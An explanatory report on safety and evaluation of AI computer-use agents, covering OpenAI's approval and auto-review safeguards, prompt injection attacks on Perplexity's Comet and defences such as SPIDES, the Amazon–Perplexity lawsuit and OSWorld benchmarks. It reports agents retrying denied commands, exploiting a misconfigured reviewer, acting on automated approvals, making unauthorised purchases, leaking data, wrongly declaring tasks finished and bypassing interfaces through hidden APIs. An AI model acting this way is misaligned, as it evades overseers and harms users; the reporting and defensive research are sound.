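OpenAI wanted the agent to refuse some actions altogether, including transfers between financial accounts. ChatGPT agent refused 89.0% of high-stakes financial tasks, a lower rate than the two versions of its predecessor, Operator, which refused 92% and 98%. A confirmation request might still have stopped some of the tasks it didn't refuse, but only if the user changed their mind about what they had asked for.

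Asking for confirmation also works only if the agent waits for the answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra asked for permission to take certain actions 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised that the messages were automated. Astra often suspected that the environment was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its actions.

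When ChatGPT agent's visual browser entered a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, OpenAI switched on Watch Mode for the rest of the task. In this mode, the agent stopped whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation. A user could start the agent on a long report and leave, but had to stay active in the conversation while it sorted an inbox.

OpenAI intended Watch Mode to make people supervise the agent, but the software can detect only whether they are still there. Staufer and colleagues found a similar live oversight mode in five of the 30 agents. Live oversight suits an agent that works for half an hour on one request much better than one that works all night.

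### Automatic review

For longer work, OpenAI uses a second model for part of the supervision. Codex can run ordinary commands inside its sandbox without approval. When it tries to run certain commands outside the sandbox, a feature called auto-review sends the request to the second model, which judges whether the command is safe. If the second model judges it unsafe, the system blocks the command and returns a message that explains the decision and tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. The agent can then look for a safer method or end the task.

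This works only if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested that by starting each attempt just after a denial, in some cases with a deliberately misconfigured reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of attempts, mostly by retrying a similar command, and exploited the misconfiguration in 0.3%. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the denial. It could not have been trained on this test, because OpenAI built the test after Astra's training had finished.

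Astra complied less often when the obstacle came from the software it was using, such as an "access denied" error. It looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and many people would also look for a workaround in them. But an agent cannot always tell from an error message whether the cause is a technical fault or a decision by the owner.

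The reviewer can make mistakes too. OpenAI tested for this in dots, the always-on agents it launched on 29 September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and follows up on recurring work by email, text message or Slack. The researchers edited records from employees' dots so that an action no longer had permission, for example by deleting the sentence where the user allowed it. They made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including spending money and disclosing private data. They also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to measure how often the reviewer would interrupt normal work.

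The reviewer caught most of the forbidden actions but was somewhat weaker where the user's permission was ambiguous. For example, "Sort out the hotel" might or might not include paying for it. A human reviewer would probably find the same cases hardest.

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added another monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI says its safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

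### The computer-use safety benchmark

OpenAI reports overall scores for harmful side effects on its internal computer use safety benchmark, where lower is better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% and GPT-6 Astra 2.4%. With automatic review, the scores fell to 4.3% and 1.8%. Automatic review thus cut Sol's score by about four-fifths, but Astra's already low score by only a quarter.

OpenAI chose tasks that were likely to provoke misbehaviour, so the percentages do not mean that Sol caused harm in a fifth of ordinary tasks. It counted what it calls misaligned outcomes, meaning unintended consequences of the agent's actions. The system card gives more detail on what appears to be the same kind of test. The agent works in realistic office applications for email, messaging, project management and sales. The instructions are ambiguous, several files or contacts look alike, and the permissions are complicated,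 but each task can be completed safely. For example, an agent could send a file to the wrong one of two similar contacts, or buy something that the user had only asked about.

The card's figures come from a different setup, so they are not comparable with those above. They compare the models with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and get approval. Users get the policy by default.

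| Misaligned outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
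| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted services | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most common failures involve purchases, leaks of private data and messages. A sandbox has to permit the actions behind them, or the agent couldn't do office work. The policy helped most with transactions, perhaps because a purchase has an obvious last step where the agent can ask the user. Private data can leak in the middle of a task, such as when the agent pastes a paragraph into the wrong document, and the policy made no real difference to leaks for Astra.

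OpenAI also ran the benchmark from the launch announcement on three Claude models, without automatic review. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 11.5% and Claude Fable 5 18.3%. OpenAI used the same simple harness for every model and left out its own products' extra protections, but the companies' computer tools and built-in safeguards still differed. OpenAI also designed the test. The large gap between Sol and Astra is easier to interpret than the ranking of rival companies, because both models come from OpenAI.

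All of these figures measure harm, not completed work, so an agent that did nothing would get the best possible score, 0%. They also come from separate tasks, whereas a dot may handle many in a row with different permissions for each. When OpenAI explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task, the dot adapted correctly in all 17 cases. OpenAI then gave dots a series of related tasks in which they had to work out the changing limits from business records and earlier decisions. No severe violations occurred, but moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, rose from 8.6% to 19.7% of attempts when the number of tasks between the first and the last increased from five to ten.

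## Comet and the open web: misleading pages and sites that refuse agents

Perplexity, known for its AI search engine, released its Comet browser in 2025. Comet works much like Google Chrome but includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can browse and shop for the user. The Assistant works on websites that Perplexity doesn't control. Attackers can place text on some of these sites to mislead it, and some companies, including Amazon, don't want it on their sites.

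### How Comet works

Comet runs on the user's own computer, but the Assistant depends on Perplexity's servers. In a US appeals court ruling on Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) wrote that the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. It may also send browsing history that could be relevant to the task. Only the browser on the user's computer communicates with the website.

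Perplexity says the Assistant behaves like an efficient human shopper. It starts only when the user asks, but can then take many steps by itself, often in accounts where the user is already logged in. At the end of 2025, it still lacked the approval steps that ChatGPT agent has.

In a separate dispute over browsing history, the plaintiffs in a class action lawsuit against Perplexity question whether Comet's setting for access to that history works (Chen, *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse*, Engadget, 30 November 2026).

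### The Reddit attack and Perplexity's response

In 2025, Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib described a prompt injection attack on Comet in a post on the blog of Brave, which makes a rival browser. Malicious instructions in Reddit comments made the agent send out sensitive data from the user's logged-in accounts. The attacker didn't need to break into Reddit or the user's computer, because anyone can post a comment. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the attack as a demonstration on a real product.

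Amazon later cited security research on Comet in its lawsuit. Perplexity replied that it had addressed any such risks and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. The judges found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping website, and it wasn't Amazon's. But the judges were deciding whether Amazon was likely to suffer harm, so their finding doesn't establish that Comet is safe for its users.

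### Why a web page can redirect an agent

A language model receives the user's request and the text of the page in one stream. The harness can mark which part came from the user, and developers train models to give that part priority. The model still has to infer whether each sentence is an instruction to follow or just part of the page's content.

A single snapshot of a shopping page might give the model the shop's product description, a stranger's review and the last digits of the user's saved card. If the review contains an instruction addressed to the agent, the model has to recognise that the reviewer has no authority over the task. It can't ignore every instruction on a page, because ordinary sites contain many legitimate ones, such as "Choose a delivery date" or "Accept the terms to continue".

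Attackers can run their own website, post on a site the user trusts, or buy an advertisement that appears inside a trusted page. Older browser protections do little against any of these. For example, the same-origin policy generally stops a program on one website from reading another site's data, but an agent can read a private message on one site and type it into a form on another. Many useful tasks require the agent to move information this way.

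### How well ChatGPT agent resisted

OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent and the two versions of Operator against prompt injection in 2025. The table gives the share of cases in which each model resisted while using the visual browser.

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
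| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 67% | 58% | 75% |

ChatGPT agent was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions but slightly worse than the o3 version of Operator at protecting data. In the test where the agent had to find the data first, it failed a third of the time. This is surprising because each extra step needed to fetch the data gives the model another chance to detect that something is wrong.

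With the text browser, ChatGPT agent ignored irrelevant instructions and attempts to extract data in 99.5% of cases. OpenAI generated those cases artificially, while the visual browser tests used scenarios that human testers had found when trying to break the system. The gap between the two results may therefore come from better attacks in the visual tests as much as from the type of browser.

These figures measure the model alone, without the monitors, confirmations and network limits around it. The complete product probably resisted more attacks, but OpenAI gave no figure for it. A 5% failure rate could still let many attacks succeed, because an attacker can put the same text on thousands of pages.

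### How the harness changes resistance

The harness determines which parts of a page to send to the model and how often to repeat the user's request. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these choices affect security in *Harness Matters*. They built 158 prompt injection tasks, 160 tasks in which the user asked for something harmful, and 187 tasks with deceptive page design, such as misleading pop-ups or form fields for unnecessary information.

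An attack can fail because the agent resisted it or because the agent couldn't operate the page. To distinguish the two, the researchers paired each attack with a harmless version that required the same clicks and typing. If the attack failed and the agent also failed the harmless version, they excluded the case. The attack success rate is the share of remaining cases in which the attack succeeded.

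The study tested six open-source harnesses with seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Across all three kinds of attack, 32.55% of attempts succeeded. For prompt injection alone, the success rate ranged from 8.04% in the Skyvern 1.0 harness to 49.44% in SeeAct, even though both used the same set of models.

An agent built on a more resistant model was not always more resistant itself. On average, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 77.10% of attacks and GPT-4o resisted 60.88%. In the Agent-E harness, however, GPT-4o resisted 83.79% and Claude resisted 75.19%. In Skyvern 2.0, GPT-4o resisted only 42.89%.

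Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial systems with their default models. Prompt injections succeeded in 14.29% of cases against Google's computer-use agent, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 16.67% against Anthropic's, running Claude Haiku 4.5. Deceptive design worked more often, at 25.51% against Google's agent and 22.12% against Anthropic's. These results aren't comparable with OpenAI's because the attacks were different. They also don't apply to the companies' strongest models of late 2026.

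To find out why the harnesses differed, the researchers changed one feature at a time, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled attacks from web pages. Skyvern 1.0 instructs the model to keep its plan tied to the user's goal. With this instruction, the planning stage stopped 70.73% of the attacks that reached it, compared with 54.05% without it. Agent-E divides the work between several model roles, so one model might summarise a malicious instruction as a step in a plan, which another might then treat as trusted. Giving the planner the user's original request raised its share of stopped attacks from 19.35% to 43.59%. Agent-E also passes on only the parts of a page that seem relevant. Removing this filter had a smaller effect, lowering the share of attacks stopped when the agent reads the page from 56.94% to 50.70%.

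Some agents behaved unsafely even on pages with no attack text, where training a model to recognise malicious instructions won't help much. In one task, the agent had to choose a course on a form that also had a field for a credit card number, and it could fill in the number just because the field was there. On the prompt injection pages, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50.00% of cases without attack text and 49.37% of cases with an explicit attack. The researchers suggest that obvious attack wording sometimes alerts the model.

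Agents can also stop following a reminder partway through a task. Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that asked for a card number at the end. It had instructions not to provide sensitive information, and at first it refused to fill in the field. But it didn't notice that it had already submitted the form, so it kept trying. After several attempts, it treated the card number as necessary and entered it.

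The most secure harness, Agent-E, resisted 79.76% of attacks but could handle only 61.33% of the tasks. Skyvern 2.0 resisted 58.01% of attacks and could handle 85.25% of the tasks. The two programs differ in many ways, so the gap of about 24 points in capability is not due to any one defence.

### SPIDES: hiding untrusted text from the model

A reminder still relies on the model to make the right choice. Zverev and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to the defence have repeatedly defeated protections that work only most of the time. Their system, SPIDES, puts the decision in the harness and keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the browser.

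The user lists the websites whose operators they trust. Those operators then use two labels on the parts of their pages to show whether they can vouch for the content and who may read it. For example, a shop would mark its product descriptions as trusted, customer reviews as untrusted and the user's card details as readable only by the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on an unlisted site as untrusted.

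When the agent opens the shop's page, the harness replaces the review and the card details with placeholders such as `[var_2]`. The model can still find the product and put it in the basket, because neither step depends on the hidden text. If the task requires the review, the model can send the placeholder to a second model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. Or it can reveal the review to itself, in which case the harness marks the whole conversation as untrusted.

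Zverev and colleagues write the conversation's label as a pair (I, R), where I is either trusted or untrusted and R is the set of permitted readers. Revealing data can only make the label stricter. An untrusted review changes I to untrusted, and data that only the user and the shop may read shrinks R to those two.

The harness checks the label before each action. On a trusted site, where the user may be logged in, the agent can make a click that could place an order only if no untrusted content has influenced the agent. It can type into a form without submitting it if no untrusted content has influenced the agent or if the site is allowed to read the data. If an action breaks these rules, the harness asks the user to approve it. The harness always blocks tools that run arbitrary code in the browser.

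Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked practice websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, so whenever an attacker's instruction reached the main model, they replaced the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wanted. In this test, 97.6% of the instruction attacks succeeded against an undefended agent using GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had no chance to refuse, so this figure does not estimate how often Sol would follow such instructions.

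No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of the five models. SOPGuard, an earlier defence that asks for approval when data moves between websites, let through 53.2% to 73.2% of the attacks. It doesn't stop an agent from posting private account details in a public comment on the same site, for example. Another defence, UCM, hides untrusted text but lets a second model pass simple values, such as a number, back to the agent. It blocked every injected instruction, but 43.3% to 63.3% of attacks succeeded when the attacker supplied false data instead. There were only six such scenarios.

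The protection reduced the number of completed tasks for three of the five models. These results are averages across tasks that required the agent to act on hidden data and tasks that did not.

| Model | No defence | SPIDES | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.1% | 86.1% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.2% | 77.2% | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.9% | 82.2% | −6.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.9% | 69.3% | +0.4 |
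| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.2% | 67.1% | +8.9 |

The gain for Claude Opus 5.5 came from fewer refusals. Some tasks included passwords or phishing messages, and the model provider's safety filters blocked the undefended agent when it received them. SPIDES avoided some of these refusals by hiding the passwords from the main model.

SPIDES also raised the estimated cost of a task from $0.17–$0.66 without a defence to $0.37–$1.42, depending on the model. It requested the user's approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard. The researchers assumed an ideal user who approves every legitimate request and rejects every dangerous one. Real users will make mistakes, so the 0% attack rate is a best case.

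SPIDES also can't guarantee a truthful answer. A misleading review can't trigger a purchase, but the second model may still report its contents to the user. The system works only with text snapshots of pages, not screenshots, and its guarantees depend on correct labels.

### How websites refuse agents

SPIDES needs website operators to label their pages for agents, but some operators would rather keep agents out. A common tool for this is `robots.txt`, a file that lists the parts of a site automated programs should not visit. Following it is voluntary. Operators have mostly used it for crawlers, which collect large numbers of pages, and people disagree about whether it should apply to an agent that opens one page at a user's request.

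A login wall keeps out anonymous visitors, but an agent like Comet's Assistant works inside the user's own session. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, can interrupt an agent, but the user can solve it and let the agent continue.

Sites can also check the user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself. A simple rule can block an agent that includes its name there, but site operators have to guess from behaviour when an agent sends the same string as an ordinary browser. This gives developers a reason not to identify their agents, and Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index do not disclose by default that they are AI.

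### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity's decision not to identify the Assistant in this way is central to its dispute with Amazon. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says that it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customer accounts, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's identification after the block.

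Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. It also complained that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which would make shopping on Amazon worse. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes Amazon as saying that trespass is still unlawful when it "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threats bullying. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), it argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling. Amazon has a commercial interest, since it launched its own AI agents in 2025, but an agent that makes bad purchases could also drive its customers away.

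On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order until it could decide.

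The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers when the Assistant shops there. Amazon argued that Perplexity does, because its servers direct the Assistant. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout without Apple entering Amazon's systems.

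The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith wrote that the law applies to people and companies, and that the Assistant is a tool. He reasoned that the user enters Amazon's computers with the tool's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. In the Facebook case, the court had assumed without discussion that the company had access. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary Comet users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The law is mainly criminal, so courts resolve real ambiguities in it against liability.

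The ruling covers only the injunction and the evidence then before the court. The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, or whether Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself. Amazon can still set terms of service that restrict what its customers do on the site.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against AI agents' unintended actions and should set the terms on which agents enter their sites (summarised by MLex, 2026). On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

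Amazon then switched from hacking law to contract law in an amended complaint filed on 21 September, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. If Amazon can prove that, it may be able to reopen the question of access, since the ruling applies only to the facts the judges had.

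Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Amazon had asked Meta to remove it from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon said that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a message saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted.

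## OSWorld: what the main tests of desktop work measure

When an agent fails to buy something on Amazon, it may have made a mistake, or Amazon may have blocked it. To compare agents fairly, researchers set up their own computers and websites, where every agent works under the same conditions. The best-known tests of this kind for desktop work are the three versions of OSWorld: the original from 2024, a repaired version from July 2025, and OSWorld 2.0, a much harder successor from June 2026.

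### The original tasks and their repair

Xie and colleagues introduced *OSWorld* with 369 tasks in real applications, including the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office programs and the image editor GIMP. Researchers can leave out the eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, so some results cover only 361.

Each OSWorld task consists of an instruction, a saved virtual machine with the right files and windows open, and a script that inspects the machine at the end and returns a score (*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, 2026). In one task, a presentation is open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." The script only has to check whether the final presentation contains the extra slides; it doesn't track the agent's clicks.

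An agent can therefore use any method that produces the right result. But it can also damage something else on the machine without losing points, unless the scoring script checks for it. Epoch AI found that about 8% of the tasks are impossible, and the agent has to report the problem in those tasks instead of attempting a solution.

When OSWorld appeared, the best AI system completed 12.24% of the tasks and people completed 72.36%, according to systems-analysis.ru. Over the next 15 months, users reported many faults. A task can break when a website changes its layout or an application moves a setting, and a checking script can be so strict that it rejects a correct answer. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, gathered more than 300 pieces of feedback, and about ten people spent roughly two months checking them and fixing the problems. The lab released the result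 as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

Scores on the repaired version rose quickly. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Sonnet 4 at 43.9% on 28 July 2025. By June 2026, R&D World (2026) reported 78.7% for GPT-5.5, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, and by August the best score was about 86%. This is well above the human score, but the human score was measured on the 2024 tasks, before the repairs.

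High scores on OSWorld-Verified are weak evidence of how well an agent handles longer work. Most tasks take a person a few minutes and need fewer than ten steps, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld*. About 15% of tasks need only a terminal, and agents can rely heavily on Python scripts for another 30%, so an agent can score fairly well without being good with a mouse. Scores from different months are also harder to compare because the maintainers changed another 10% of the instructions after the July 2025 repair, and 10% of tasks use live data from the web.

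### Longer work in OSWorld 2.0

Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed *OSWorld 2.0* to test whole pieces of work. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 in the original.

In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim on an old-fashioned reimbursement website, following a PDF guide. It must find the amounts in receipts and emails, match them to bank records, and look up the employee's details in an earlier report. While the agent is working, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask. A language model simulates the user, answering from a fixed set of facts.

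The researchers built 31 imitations of common websites, which they can reset after each attempt. Most have invented names, such as MailHub for Gmail and TeamChat for Slack, so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't end up on the real Gmail. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, and two people completed each one to make sure it was possible.

### Partial and binary scores

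Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent that files nearly the whole expense claim correctly gets more credit than one that never opened the website. The scoring program inspects the final state for every checkpoint. Most are programmatic checks, such as whether a field contains the right amount. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its purpose, and these account for 11.53% of the total score.

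The score for one task is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ. Each c is 1 if the agent passes that checkpoint and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w add up to 1. The partial score for the whole benchmark is the average of these task scores. The binary score is the share of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint.

Suppose the expense claim had ten checkpoints of equal weight and the agent got everything right except an account code. It would score 0.9 under partial scoring and 0 under binary scoring. If the account code carried a weight of 0.3, the partial score would be 0.7 and the binary score would still be 0. An agent that made one such mistake in each of the 108 tasks could have a partial score of 90% and a binary score of 0%.

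Which score is more useful depends on whether someone checks the work before it is submitted. An agent that gets nine items out of ten right may save a lot of time if a colleague reviews every claim, but if the agent submits the claim itself, the accounts department may send it back over the one mistake.

Yuan and colleagues published these results in June 2026. The scores are for each model's better setting, with a limit of 500 steps. The fourth column, calculated from the two before it, is the average score on the tasks each model didn't finish.

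| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Average on unfinished tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% | $33.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% | $25.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% | $22.30 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 19% | $2.40 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% | $6.60 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% | $3.80 |

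GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost the same partial score, but Opus 4.7 finished noticeably more tasks. The fourth column also shows that models typically fell well short on the tasks they didn't finish. Even Claude Opus 4.8 averaged less than half the points on those tasks. Running it cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task finished.

Scores were much higher on the older test, OSWorld-Verified, where Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5%. MiniMax M3, which finished only about five of the 108 new tasks, had scored about 75% on the older test, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic.

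Task length explains part of the drop. GPT-5.5 finished 24% of the 25 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20%. Neither model finished any of the 17 tasks that take 163 minutes or more, and neither did Claude Sonnet 4.6 or MiniMax M3.

Scores also depend on the step limit. In Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the best partial score with a limit of 150 steps, at 46.7%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%. With 500 steps, the two were nearly equal at 49.5% and 49.1%. GPT-5.5 sends several actions in one step, whereas this version of Opus sent one at a time, so GPT-5.5 could do much more in 150 steps.

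### Scores since June 2026

Clark expected scores on OSWorld 2.0 to climb as they had on the first version. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, it reported a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, compared with 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparable figure from June is the partial score of 54.8%. Comparing 72.6% with the binary score of 20.6% would greatly overstate the progress.

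Even the two partial scores are not directly comparable. Yuan and colleagues used the June release, while OpenAI used only the tasks in the August release that work without internet access. The maintainers fix the versions of the tasks, websites and software in each release, and warn that results are comparable only within one release because any correction can change the scores. Leaving out the online tasks could also raise or lower the average, depending on how hard they were. The rise of almost 18 points is so large that it probably reflects better agents, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

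Small gaps between models are harder to trust because published scores for the same model differ. Yutori lists Sol at 62.7%, three points below OpenAI's figure, and Opus 5 at 70.6%, slightly above OpenAI's. Astra leads Opus 5 by only about two points, and scores can also vary between repeated runs.

Yutori's list, last updated on 3 September 2026, ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first with 77.9%. However, OpenAI notes that Anthropic modified some tasks and their grading for the results in that model's system card, and OpenAI left Fable 5.1 out of its own comparison on this test. Yutori doesn't say which grading its figure uses. It also has a stake in the list, which includes its own agent, Navigator n2, at 65.2%.

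Neither OpenAI's launch results nor Yutori's list includes a binary score for Astra. A finished task counts fully towards both scores, so with a partial score of 72.6%, Astra's binary score could be anywhere from zero to 72.6%. If Astra averaged 43% on the tasks it didn't finish, as Claude Opus 4.8 did, it finished about half of all the tasks, but if it averaged 60%, it finished only about a third.

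Researchers can also change the result by changing the harness. In the official tests, agents work through the screen, although they can open a terminal window there. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a separate role that runs commands directly on the virtual machine. It also uses Qwen 3.7-Plus as the agent, the judge and the simulated user, whereas Yuan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the simulated user. Its scores therefore measure the model and harness together, under a different judge.

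### How the agents failed

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the agents could usually click and write code well enough, but lost track of the task. In one example, an agent fills in purchase orders while a manager posts rules in TeamChat. Later messages allow an exception for one item, then raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier. GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row of the workbook. Claude Opus 4.7 left that row intact but missed an approval that arrived late.

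Some agents also guessed when they should have asked the user. In one application for a US exchange visitor's visa document, the financial certificate on file showed $12,000, but the programme cost $18,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall and asked for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted incomplete applications.

Other failures came from the software or the screen. In a computer-aided design program, agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. On a hotel website, a promotional pop-up kept moving, so its close button was somewhere else by the time an agent clicked. People can easily close a pop-up like this. Of the tasks that take a person under half an hour, only 11.1% were easy for the agents, and 44.4% were hard, meaning that five models averaged less than 0.3 on them.

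The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each attempt, and people checked the labels. GPT-5.5 itself stopped too early or wrongly declared the task finished in 90 of its 108 attempts, but ran short of steps or time in only one. This helps explain why its partial score was 49.5% whether the limit was 300 or 500 steps.

To find out where the effort went, the researchers divided the attempts into windows of five steps and classified the activity in each. The largest shares were:

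| Activity | Share |
|---|---|
| Locating things on the screen | 15.5% |
| Reasoning about how the tools and programs work | 13.8% |
| Extracting information | 12.8% |
| Carrying out actions | 10.1% |
| Checking results | 9.8% |

Recovering from errors and repairing them together took less than 7% in every model, even though 84% to 95% of attempts, depending on the model, produced results with wrong details such as incorrect values or formatting. The agents spent more time checking than repairing, and often noticed a problem without changing their plan.

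### Code instead of clicks

Agents often avoided the interface that a task was meant to test. Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 booked a hotel suite through the internal API behind the site's booking form. The agent found the API by inserting a script into the page to read the site's source code, then sent the reservation there directly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus both bought a train ticket in a similar way. In a task to combine two images in GIMP, GPT-5.5 wrote a Python script instead.

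Steelman Labs concludes that the agents bypassed most tasks instead of solving them as intended. The paper's counts support this for GPT-5.5 but not for the other agents.

| Main method, out of 108 tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, files or APIs | 77 | 15 | 18 | 14 |
| Mouse and keyboard | 5 | 29 | 15 | 12 |
| A mixture | 22 | 51 | 67 | 36 |
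| Mostly searching and retrying | 3 | 13 | 8 | 46 |

Across the four models, code was the main method in 29% of attempts. The share rises to 69% when it includes attempts that combined code with real use of the interface.

Yuan and colleagues counted unsafe shortcuts separately for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two models bypassed the visible interface in a third of their 216 attempts. In most of these cases they changed system settings or forced a program to close, and in only nine they used a hidden API. In about 14% of attempts, they read data that the application doesn't display, such as a browser's stored state.

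Using code may be a sensible choice, since a short script can replace hundreds of clicks. GPT-5.5, which relied on code the most, matched the partial score of Claude Opus 4.7 with about a quarter of the output. It scored zero on 19% of tasks, compared with 31% for Opus, but Opus finished more tasks. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that code was the reason for GPT-5.5's results.

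The other explanation is that agents write code because they are bad at using interfaces. Steelman Labs argues that finding and reverse-engineering an API is harder than the click it replaces, so an agent that could click reliably would click instead. It cites WebGames, a set of simple browser tasks that require ordinary reaction times and mouse control. People succeed at them more than 95% of the time, and models do far worse. The moving pop-up also fits this explanation.

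Some shortcuts also produced the wrong result. In one task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial about an animated slide effect and correctly identified the techniques, but then produced finished pictures instead of slide objects the user could edit. In the purchase-order task, it overwrote the protected row by changing the workbook's underlying file directly. An agent that uses an internal API may also miss a warning or a cancellation policy that the page would have displayed.

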